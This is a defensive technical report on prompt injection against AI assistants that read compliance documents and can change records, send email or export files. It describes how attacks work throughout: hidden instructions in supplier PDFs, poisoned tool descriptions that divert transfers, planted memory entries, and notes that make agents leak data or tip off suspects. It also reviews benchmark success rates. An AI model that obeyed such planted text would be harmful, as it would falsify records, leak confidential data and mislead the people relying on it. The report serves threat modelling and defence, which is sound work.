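# Prompt injection in AI tools that act on compliance data: typed tool calls, human approval, audit logs and kill switches

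## How a compliance assistant uses tools, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions that its operator or user did not give. The term dates from 2022, when most people knew these models as chatbots and a successful injection usually produced a bad answer at worst. The same kind of model now manages files and completes tasks across several applications, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes, so an injected instruction can make it take an action.

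Compliance departments have begun to use such assistants. These departments work with compliance data, the records that show, or are used to decide, whether an organisation meets its rules. Examples are control evidence, supplier reports, customer identity files, alerts and findings. Much of this data arrives in documents from outside the organisation. If an assistant reads those documents and can also change the records, anyone who writes such a document may be able to change the records through the assistant.

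### From a question to a changed record

A hypothetical payments company reviews 400 supplier documents a month, mostly audit reports, certificates and security questionnaires. For each supplier, it keeps a list of controls (safeguards the supplier must have, such as encrypted backups) with the status of each, and a list of findings (problems that someone still has to fix). An assistant with six tools helps the analysts keep both lists current.

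| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| search_documents | Finds passages in the document store that match a query |
| read_document | Returns the text of one document |
| set_control_status | Changes the recorded status of a control |
| close_finding | Marks a recorded problem as resolved |
| request_evidence | Emails the supplier to ask for a document |
| export_file | Writes records or documents to a file outside the compliance system |

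Only set_control_status and close_finding change records. The assistant calls them a combined 300 or so times a month, or about 14 times each working day.

Suppose an analyst asks the assistant to update a supplier's backup-encryption control using the supplier's latest audit report. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes a sequence of text, called its context, and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training. Ordinary software assembles the context. At first, it contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by a description of the six tools and the analyst's request.

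The model cannot open a database or send an email. It can only produce text, so developers give it a format for asking other software to act. A tool call is a structured request in that format, consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. Here the model first produces a call to search_documents with the supplier's name and the words "backup encryption". The executor, the software that carries out tool calls, runs the search and appends the matching passages to the context. Engineers call this step retrieval, and they need it because a document store holds far more text than a context can. The model runs again on the longer context and produces a read_document call, and the executor appends the text of the newest report. On the third run the model produces this:

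```json
{
  "tool": "set_control_status",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "SUP-0217",
    "control_id": "backup-encryption",
    "status": "not_met"
  }
}
```

The auditor had found the backups unencrypted, so the call is correct. The executor writes the new status to the database and appends a confirmation. On a fourth run, the model tells the analyst what changed. Every run after the first had a context that included text from someone other than the analyst or the company.

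The supplier could add one line to its PDF, in white type on a white page, instructing the assistant to mark the failed control as met. An analyst who opens the file would not see the line, but software that extracts text from a PDF commonly discards colour, so the line would enter the assistant's context like any other. The third run may then produce the same call with "met" in place of "not_met". Both values are valid, and the executor, as the company first built it, runs either.

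### Why a sentence in a document can act as a command

The model receives the company's instructions, the analyst's request and the supplier's report as a single sequence of tokens. Chat software puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the company's instructions more weight than text in a document. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes some outputs more likely than others. A sentence in the report can still influence the next token in the same way as a sentence from the analyst.

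*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates this with recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, so text the developer meant as data works as an instruction.

The CV and the supplier's PDF are examples of indirect prompt injection, where the injected text is in content the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text, as when an analyst tries to talk the assistant out of the company's rules. An indirect attacker can reach a compliance tool without the login a direct attacker needs, by getting a document into the review.

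Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. Programs query databases in SQL, and a careless web application builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately as a value, which the database never interprets as part of the command.

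A language model has no such placeholder. Developers can detect suspicious text, mark out the data sections or train the model to favour real instructions, but David C points out that these methods all impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. The executor downstream of the model can still enforce strict separation by treating every argument as plain data. This stops a supplier from smuggling a database command into the status field, but not from smuggling in "met", which is a value the field accepts.

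He proposes a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The supplier has no access to the payments company's control records and could trick the assistant, which does. On this view, a designer should assume that an attacker who can inject text can use the assistant's tools directly, and ask what the worst outcome would be.

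Even a perfect filter for instructions would leave a problem, because a useful assistant must still act on some of the claims in its documents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund which adds that the department head has approved it. The assistant should act on that claim if it is true. They argue informally from such cases that prompt injection cannot be fully prevented, because an attacker can invent circumstances that would justify any action a rule blocks, and a defender who rejects all such accounts will also reject the true ones. Supplier reviews are full of similar claims. For example, a supplier can write that the auditor retested its backup control in March and it passed, whether or not it has repaired its backups.

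Some experimental evidence supports the worry about plain falsehoods. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had models turn synthetic supplier and factory documents into structured records, and planted several kinds of text in the documents. In all six tasks, text that replaced true information with false information succeeded more often than text that told the model to override its instructions. They suggest that, unlike an override, a correction to a fact looks like ordinary use rather than an attack.

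In their impossibility argument, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian assume that the agent lacks the evidence to tell a true claim from a false one when it must act. A payments company can often get that evidence, for example by asking the audit firm whether the retest happened. The argument is therefore a strong objection to letting a model judge a claim from the document alone, but a much weaker one to a process that confirms the claim elsewhere before changing the record.

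### What published assistants do

Most published designs do not change records. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) proposes an assistant for "know your customer" (KYC) checks, in which a bank establishes who a customer is and how much risk they pose. An analyst types a question, and a model, GPT-4o-mini, selects from twelve tools that query a database of customers, accounts, transactions, sanctions matches and alerts. The model then writes a direct answer followed by the supporting details. The researchers tested the design on about 10,000 synthetic customers.

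Ten of the twelve tools are fixed lookups and summaries, such as fetching a customer's profile or tracing shared accounts. The other two run queries in Cypher, the database's query language, and one of them accepts any query the model supplies. Cypher can change and delete data as well as read it, so whether this assistant can alter a customer's file depends on the permissions of the database account behind the tool. A reviewer will not learn those permissions from the tool list, which looks read-only.

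The system prompt in this design tells the model to use only information from tool results. This is a sensible precaution against invented facts, but it does not protect against injection and could even help an attacker. Nie and colleagues also want the database to take in customer documents and reports, so a sentence written by a customer could reach the model as a tool result, which the prompt tells it to rely on. Untrusted text therefore has to mean any text by someone with no authority to instruct the assistant, wherever it is stored, including a supplier's report in the company's own database.

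Drafting is the other common use. In the United States, a financial institution that suspects money laundering or fraud files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of preparing a report among several AI components, which identify the likely type of crime, fetch news and sanctions data, write the narrative and check it. A human investigator then edits the draft. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts' completeness at 3.52 out of 5 on average, so the drafts still need substantial editing. An investigator can correct a false sentence, but will find it harder to notice a fact that the model left out because of text in a fetched article.

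Screening the news for reports of wrongdoing is a clear example of instructions and data sharing one input. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the most relevant passages from each document and combines them in a single query with a question, such as how risky a named person's activities are on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then averages the scores across documents, which limits the effect of one planted article. If there are ten articles, lowering one score from 0.9 to 0 lowers the mean by 0.09. Someone who can plant several articles can change the mean more.

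Vendors have moved closer to letting assistants act. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* includes a KYC screener that assembles files, reviews source documents and packages doubtful cases for compliance staff, either alongside an analyst or on its own schedule. Anthropic says users approve the work before anyone files or acts on it. Iceberg Security's *Integrator & operator documentation* describes a small demonstration system on mock data, with tools that open a case, file a draft report and escalate, all of which require human approval. The invented payments company has gone further than either, because its assistant changes a control's status without human approval.

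Some of these designs use the prompt itself to address injection. Anthropic's *kyc-doc-parse*, a file of instructions for turning a new customer's documents into a structured record, tells the model to extract data only and never to execute instructions found in the documents. The warning is useful, but it sits in the same context as the documents and cannot enforce anything. A companion file, *kyc-rules* on skills.sh, treats the firm's own rules as trusted and the applicant's record as a product of untrusted documents. Developers can easily overlook the second point, because a table of extracted fields looks like company data even though every value in it came from the applicant.

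### What is particular to compliance data

In a compliance review, the party under assessment writes or forwards the evidence that the assistant reads. As Anthropic notes in its instructions for customer files, "Onboarding documents are supplied by the applicant", and the payments company asks each supplier for its reports and feeds them to the assistant. An attacker can therefore be sure that planted text will reach the assistant, whereas an attacker targeting a general-purpose assistant has to plant text somewhere and hope that the assistant finds it. The assessed party also knows roughly what the reviewer will ask and gains from a false answer, since a status of "met" may mean, for the supplier with unencrypted backups, keeping the contract.

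A supplier could lie in its report, but a hidden instruction lets it get the same false result without a visible lie. The readable part of the PDF still records the failed test, so an analyst who checks it finds an accurate report beside an inaccurate record, which looks like a clerical error. The supplier runs a risk that an anonymous attacker does not, because its name is on the document and anyone who extracts the text can find the hidden line. That risk should deter some suppliers, but not one that expects nobody to look, and the culprit may be a single employee who prepared the PDF.

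Naik and colleagues note that a bank must write a suspicious activity report without tipping off the report's subject. An assistant that can send email could therefore do damage with a message that would be harmless in another department.

Compliance records are also used as evidence for years. Filers must keep the supporting documents for a suspicious activity report for at least five years, and law enforcement uses the reports both in current investigations and to study longer trends. An external auditor may sample the payments company's control records, and next year's review will start from them. Errors can spread sooner when software reuses past records. The system built by Naik and colleagues drafts new narratives using a memory of past narratives and outcomes, so one corrupted report could shape the next. When the payments company discovers its false "met", an analyst can reset the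 field in seconds, but finding everyone who relied on it takes much longer, and the company can only do it if it recorded when the status changed and on what evidence.

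## Listing the routes from a document to a tool, and the harm each can do

David C advises teams to assume that an attacker who can inject text can also use the assistant's tools. A team can apply this advice by making a threat inventory with one row for each source of text. Each row lists who can write to the source, which tools the assistant can call after reading it, and the most damaging call those tools allow.

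### Building the inventory

The list of sources starts from the model's context, because text outside it cannot influence the output. A team can save the complete context from a sample of real tasks and mark where each part came from. This is more reliable than working from the product's documentation, which may omit text that other software adds. At the payments company, the saved contexts might include file names and each PDF's title and author fields, which a supplier can fill with any text.

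For each source, the team names the least trusted person who can write to it, regardless of who owns the system that stores the text. For example, an internal support ticket may be mostly a customer's email that an employee pasted in.

A tool is reachable from a source if the executor would run a call to the tool once the source's text is in the context. In the company's first version of its assistant, all six tools are available on every run, so a sentence in any supplier's report can reach all six. A source can also reach the tools of another assistant. If this assistant wrote comments on findings, and a second assistant read the comments and emailed summaries to managers, a sentence in a supplier's report could reach the second assistant's email tool.

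To fill in the worst call, the team assumes that the attacker can choose any tool and arguments that the executor accepts. This call is often worse than the obvious misuse. For example, a report from supplier SUP-0217 could change that supplier's own control to "met". It could also mark a competitor's controls as failed, because the executor accepts any supplier's identifier. The team should note beside each worst call whether the company could reverse it and who would probably notice.

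In the company's first inventory, every row would list the same six tools, which means the designers have not yet limited what the assistant can do after it reads an outsider's text.

### Where planted text can sit

Uploaded files are the largest source for most compliance assistants, and people and software do not see the same things in them. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) compares what extraction software, a human examiner and a language model each see in evidence from seized computers and phones. The suspect wrote or controlled most of that evidence, much as a supplier writes its own audit file. A photograph's metadata, such as the recorded location, can reach the model without the examiner seeing it, like the supplier's white-on-white line, because examiners do not routinely open those fields. Text inside an image is easy for a person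 to read but never reaches a model that accepts only text.

They call this difference a perception gap, and its size depends on the tools in use. An examiner who reads the extracted text instead of the formatted page will also see the white line. A team can therefore go through its file types and check whether text in each place it can appear reaches both the analyst and the model.

Emails, tickets and transaction records also contain free text from outsiders. When a supplier answers a request_evidence email, the payments company files the reply in its document store, where the assistant can find it. An assistant that handles money-laundering alerts reads payment references, the short notes that payers type to explain a transfer. The payer may be the person the alert concerns. Web pages can reach an assistant that has no browsing tool, for example when an employee saves a supplier's security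 page to the document store.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. They enter the context at the start of every task, and the model uses each tool according to its description. The payments company wrote its own six descriptions, so only its employees can change them. If it connected a tool from an outside provider, someone outside the company could change that tool's description. Such tools are often connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an assistant discover and call tools on other servers.

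In *VIGIL*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show what a dishonest provider could do with a tool description. Their description of a money-transfer tool cites an invented "Regulation 88-B", which supposedly blocks direct transfers and requires the money to go to an audit account. In their worked example, a user asks to send $50 to a friend, and the agent sends $99,999 to the attacker as a required compliance step. Another of their tools is presented as a mandatory compliance check, but it copies a channel's messages to an outside server and returns a false clearance, so the agent carries on as normal.

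Both tools come from a benchmark of 959 constructed cases, not from real attacks. Lin and colleagues argue that more capable models are at greater risk because they follow rules more faithfully, but their main experiments do not test this because they use two strong models and no weak ones. The forged regulation is still a particular concern for compliance tools, because they apply regulations and their users expect new ones.

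A poisoned tool description can do harm even if the assistant never uses that tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking assistant with an account-backup tool, whose description contains an instruction to send account details to an outside address before any transfer. When the user requests a transfer, the model adds an email step without ever calling the backup tool. Shi, Wang and colleagues then poisoned about 40% of the tools in a public test environment, choosing ones the assistant seldom used. The assistant still completed most of the users' tasks, so a user who checked only the requested result might have noticed nothing. An inventory should therefore list an outside provider's tool description as a route that can affect every tool in every task.

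Stored memory should also have a row. Some assistants keep a file of notes that software adds to the context at the start of each session, and some keep a list of scheduled tasks. An instruction that gets into either one can take effect after the original document is gone. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 66 attacks of this kind on a personal assistant running each of five models. To succeed, an attack had to get the assistant to store the instruction and then act on it in a later session.

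The models differed greatly in how often the assistant stored the instruction. It saved the instruction to its timed task list in 28 of 30 attempts with Qwen3-235B-A22B, but in only one with GPT-5.4. Stored instructions usually led to the harmful action in later sessions. Of the 30 attempts on Qwen, 23 did so in the first later session and 21 in the fifth. GPT-5.4 acted on its one stored instruction in four of the five sessions. Xu and colleagues found no measurable decay over the five sessions on any model.

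The assistants were also told that they could inspect and edit their own stored files, but none removed or changed a planted entry. Warnings in the prompt and labels marking the stored text as untrusted made some models save instructions less often, but rarely stopped a model from following one already saved. It is therefore better to intervene when the assistant writes to memory, and an inventory should treat that write as a consequential call. The people who can write to memory include everyone whose text the assistant has read while able to save notes.

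The payments company's assistant has no memory file, but its records could serve as one if they held free text that a later session reads, such as a written reason for closing a finding.

### What an attacker could want

A team can complete an inventory more easily when it knows what each outsider could gain. Breitinger and colleagues adapt their list of attackers' objectives from older work on anti-forensics, the practice of making evidence unavailable or useless. The list includes suppressing true evidence, fabricating false evidence and discrediting the investigator's tools. If an assistant can act, an attacker could also use it to take actions in the investigator's own systems. In compliance work, five aims cover most of what an attacker would want.

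The most direct harm is a false favourable finding, such as a "met" for a supplier with unencrypted backups. A customer under monitoring may prefer to have the assistant close an alert or describe it as routine. A suppressed alert can be harder to discover than a false finding. An auditor who samples control records may come across the false "met", but an analyst has little reason to reopen an alert that has left the queue.

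Other attackers want data. The document store holds audit reports that list the weaknesses of hundreds of suppliers, and a KYC system holds copies of customers' identity documents. To leak this data, an attacker needs a path out of the company, such as an email or export tool. Even a field restricted to permitted values can carry a little information to someone who can see it.

An attacker may instead want to discredit the record. A supplier in a contract dispute could gain if the assistant logged that its evidence was corrupt, or changed so many statuses that nobody trusted the rest. The individual entries need not favour the supplier, as long as it can later argue that the company's records are unreliable.

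The last aim is to learn of an investigation, and the person under investigation needs very little information to do so. A single web request to an address they control reveals that someone has opened the file with an assistant. An unexpected email asking where a deposit came from, or a status change they can see in an app, may also be enough.

Someone who receives such a warning can move money or destroy records before the authorities act, and a later correction won't make them forget it. Where the law forbids tipping off, the institution also has a legal problem, because its own assistant sent the warning. Whether an unintended message counts as a breach will depend on the jurisdiction, so the compliance team should ask its lawyers before deployment. An inventory for an assistant that handles investigations should therefore mark every call that produces a signal outside the institution,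 however harmless its text.

### What read-only tools prevented in the forensic study

In October 2026, Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated three attacks that needed different permissions. They prepared disk images of invented evidence and put notes in them as ordinary, visible text. The examiner questioned gemma-4-12b, a small open model running on the examiner's workstation. The model reached the evidence through Autopsy, a forensic examination program, using 18 tools that could read the case but not change it.

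One disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note, written to look like an image classifier's output, that labeled the animals triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model said no. The model needed only read access for this attack to work. It mentioned the note in its answer, so an attentive examiner could have checked the photographs.

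Another disk held a note asking the assistant to record in the examiner's working folder that the evidence was unreliable. Autopsy's tools could not write files, so the attack relied on a separate file-writing tool that the examiner had attached. The note did not give the folder's location, but the model found it and wrote the false warning there.

The third attack aimed to alert the suspect. A note claimed that the assistant had to register its review at a web address before reporting any result. The attack needed a tool for fetching web pages and an open network connection. The model considered that the note might be an attack but made the request anyway, and the request reached the researchers' server.

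The read-only tools would have prevented the file write and the web request, but they did not prevent the false answer about the photographs. At the payments company, removing every tool except search_documents and read_document would stop a supplier's hidden line from changing a record directly. But the assistant could still tell the analyst that the auditor had found the backups encrypted, and the analyst could then enter "met" by hand.

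The software that ran the model required the examiner's approval before each tool call by default, but a setting let the examiner allow all calls with one click. Breitinger and colleagues therefore consider the approvals a weak safeguard.

Each reported demonstration is a single run, so the study shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. In wider testing, the model often failed to find or open the planted note, and larger models fell for the notes less often. The researchers have not yet tested the large commercial models that a compliance product might use. An attacker may have an advantage against such a product, however, because if the vendor ships the same prompts to every customer, anyone with a copy can study them in advance.

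A false statement is also less persuasive when the model can check it. The Autopsy tools returned files as text, so gemma-4-12b could not see the photographs. When the researchers gave it a tool that supplied the images, it reported that the note contradicted them. However, this change defeated the attack on only one of the two models they tried. The researchers also cite a 2026 study by Thornton, in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. By contrast, Watson and colleagues found false facts to be the more effective attack when models extracted data from documents. The difference may be that a code reviewer can check a claim against the code, whereas an extraction model has only the document that contains the false claim.

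### Attacks outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral described in 2025, was an exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for workplace email and documents. Breitinger and colleagues cite it among the "zero-click" exploits that researchers have demonstrated on working products. In these attacks, a crafted email, invitation or shared document makes the assistant send out data from its context without the user clicking anything. The attacks got past classifiers built to detect them. EchoLeak matters for compliance because a company's assistant reads outsiders' email in the same way, but it is cited as a demonstration, with no known victim.

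Other evidence comes from instructions that strangers planted on public websites for their own purposes. In April 2026, Google researchers reported searching for such text in a web archive. The archive collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers looked for known patterns, then used a model and human reviewers to remove false matches. The remaining text included pranks, attempts to influence search results, text meant to keep AI agents away, and some malicious instructions. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers' conclusion that they "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks". The search did not include social media.

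Google explained that many of the early matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote injections to discuss them. A compliance team that scans its own documents should expect harmless matches too. For example, a supplier's security report may describe prompt injection because the supplier has tested its defences against it.

The security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live web pages in the same week. One contained a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and instructions for completing the transfer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Others were meant to delete files or obtain a secret key. The article reports no victim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that such text does sometimes work, with smaller models complying in up to 8% of cases when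 they received pages as plain text.

In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the case closest to compliance work. A web page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 attempts to inject instructions, most of them invisible to a shopper. They were meant to make ad-review software approve the advertisement on the grounds that a compliance team had already validated it.

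Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertisement review, but adds that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. The page is strong evidence that someone made some effort to deceive an automated reviewer, though it is unknown whether the hidden text led any reviewer to approve the advertisement.

None of these cases is a confirmed attack on a compliance tool. This is only mildly reassuring, because assistants that can change compliance records are new and a successful injection may look like a clerical error. A company that discovered one might also prefer not to publish it.

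In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 sources on models for fraud detection and investigation and found adversarial testing "usually absent". One of the most thoroughly evaluated systems worked through 500 credit-card fraud investigations. Its developers measured how well it recovered evidence and whether its reasoning was consistent, but published no test in which someone tried to deceive it. Gabani points out that real case records can contain text an attacker wrote, so evaluations should include such tests.

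The July 2026 review is limited because Gabani classified the sources alone, did not attempt an exhaustive search, and could include only published work. Vendors may also run attack tests that they keep private, and someone judging a product can ask for those results. An accuracy figure from ordinary cases is no substitute, because nobody in those cases is trying to change the answer.

### The completed inventory for the six tools

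Arranging the payments company's inventory by tool is convenient because every source reaches all six tools. The table lists the most likely source for each call. It assumes the company's first version, in which request_evidence accepts any recipient and message text, and export_file accepts any destination.

Changes to records are easier to correct, provided someone notices them, than an email the company has sent or a file an outsider has copied, neither of which it can recall. A team that looked only for tools with permission to edit the database would miss the two calls whose harm is hardest to undo.

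The reading tools have little effect alone, but they can retrieve data that another tool then leaks. A planted sentence could make the assistant search for a competitor's audit report, read it, and email its contents to the attacker.

| Likeliest source of planted text | Worst reachable call | Harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's audit report | search_documents, with a query for other suppliers' weaknesses | Brings confidential passages into the context, where a later call can send them out | Nothing to reverse unless a later call sends them out |
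| File name or passage in a search result | read_document, on a competitor's report or a second planted file | Exposes more confidential text, or adds further instructions | As for search_documents; ending the session clears the context |
| Hidden line in an audit report | set_control_status, marking a failed control as met | False favourable finding; the supplier may keep a contract it should lose | Status resets in seconds; decisions that relied on it may not be reversible |
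| Supplier's email claiming a repair | close_finding, on a problem that still exists | The problem leaves the list and nobody fixes it | An analyst can reopen it, but data remains exposed in the meantime |
| Any supplier document or saved web page | request_evidence, with confidential text or a sign of suspicion in the message | Leaked data, or a warning to a supplier under investigation | None once the email arrives |
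| Any supplier document or saved web page | export_file, writing many records to a place outsiders can read | Large leak of supplier or customer data | The company can delete the file, but not copies already taken |

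## Measuring how often injected instructions succeed

The inventory assumes that an attacker can make the model produce any call. Published measurements do not support relying on a good model or a text filter without further controls. Most injected instructions fail in tests, and models have improved quickly, but an attacker with 15 attempts still succeeds against leading 2026 models in roughly 2% to 9% of test scenarios. Someone who studies one product can succeed far more often. Measuring still helps a team choose a model and notice when an update has made its tool more vulnerable.

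### How a benchmark scores attacks and useful work

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended action takes place. Many researchers measure it with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026). Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal.

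*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes the benchmark's scoring. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it, such as in the body of an email, and runs the agent on the user's task. A program then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. This gives three figures: the task completion rate without an attack, the task completion rate under attack, and the attack success rate.

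The checks are separate because an agent can complete the user's task and also carry out the attacker's instructions. For example, the payments company's assistant could record the correct status for a control and also email a competitor's audit report to the attacker. Completion rates also help identify useless defences. An assistant that refuses to read any document has an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless to an analyst. An attack can also disrupt work without achieving its goal. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, one ready-made attack succeeded in 23.6% of cases and cut the completion rate from 48% to 27%.

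AgentDojo is less informative about compliance work than its wide use suggests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, note that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. A defence can score well on such tasks by making the agent ignore what it reads. The same defence would stop an assistant from updating a control, because the assistant has to take the new status from the supplier's report. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the agent must act on what it reads, and none combined strong protection with useful work and fast responses.

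### LivePI: the same attacks through different routes

Tests with simulated email and files can miss problems that arise in working software. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) therefore installed the OpenClaw agent on a virtual machine and connected it to working test accounts for email and group chat, the web, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Their May 2026 benchmark has 169 cases, each combining a route into the agent's context, a way of presenting the attack, and a harmful goal, such as forwarding a summary of private email or disabling the firewall.

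Zhao and colleagues ran the cases on five models. They counted a success only if the planted text affected the agent's behaviour and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged the transcripts, and if a goal would leave traces, such as sent emails or changed settings, the researchers inspected those too.

| Route (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
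|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Public web notes (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All routes (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of routes. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of them group-chat messages. Without those, its rate would be 3 in 154, or about 2%. A buyer who compared only the totals would learn little about how any of these models handles supplier documents.

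The group-chat failures were at least partly OpenClaw's fault. It gave messages from every group member the same label as the user's own requests, while it labelled text from tools as tool results. A more resistant model might not have helped, but a developer could correct the label. The payments company can check its saved contexts for the same mistake, such as a supplier's emailed reply labelled as an analyst's request.

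Local documents are the closest match to supplier reports, although LivePI used a plain to-do file rather than an audit report. GLM-5 failed in half the cases in this test and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. All the attacks followed fixed templates and could not adapt to the model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer.

The researchers then added a filter for suspicious text and a set of rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack succeeded, and the rules interrupted only nine of 899 calls in ordinary tasks. But the defence was designed for the kinds of attack in LivePI. The result is therefore good evidence that simple rules outside the model can block known kinds of attack, but weak evidence about attacks that the rules' writers did not anticipate.

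### Results for newer models

Success rates from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because newer models do much better on comparable tests. Hashmi and colleagues report that in InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, attackers succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 in 24% of cases, and in 47% when they reinforced the injected instruction.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Gray Swan collects attacks in contests called arenas and tries a selection of them on new models. The attacks are already written, so they do not adapt to the model under test, but the benchmark does estimate how often at least one of several attempts would succeed.

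The Claude Opus 5 figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026), as excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Gray Swan itself published the Gemini 4 figures in a tracker it launched in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

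| Model | Test | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | No, stored attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | No, stored attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | No, stored attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Partly: OpenAI trained it to find attacks that work | Average per query | 0.21% |
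| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | Not stated in iAfrica's report | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | Not stated in iAfrica's report | 15 | 2.5% |

These figures do not rank the models reliably. Anthropic's card puts an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's puts it at 27.0%, though both refer to Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI used attacks from the 2026 arenas up to April, and Anthropic may have used a different selection or set-up. Since the same model's score differs by seven points between the two cards, the gap between 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra may partly reflect differences in testing.

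A buyer should also ask which kind of injection a vendor's figure covers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The indirect rate is the relevant one for a tool that reads suppliers' documents.

Success rates also depend on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, as VentureBeat reported from its system card. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

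Some models are very easy to attack. On Gray Swan's tracker, attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts in 94.3% of cases. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A bank might prefer such a model because customer files would never leave its systems, but the bank would then depend much more on guards, the software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. Researchers have also compared guards on open-weight models.

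Tests of office work resemble compliance work more closely than coding tests do. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Because PromptArmor works in AI security and has a commercial interest in such findings, a buyer should treat the benchmark as a source of test ideas until others have reproduced its results.

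### Instruction training, marking and detectors

Much of the improvement comes from training. Developers show a model many documents containing instructions that conflict with the user's request, and reward it for completing the request and ignoring the document's instructions. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to produce such attacks automatically. OpenAI uses these attacks to train and test its other models. GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% may therefore partly reflect familiarity with this style of attack, and Gray Swan's test is a better guide to how the model handles attacks from elsewhere.

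Training a model on more examples of successful attacks does not always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 successful attacks, and retrained the model separately on each set. They then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their weakness. In the worst case, attacks succeeded in 19 tasks against the model trained on the larger set and in 11 against the other.

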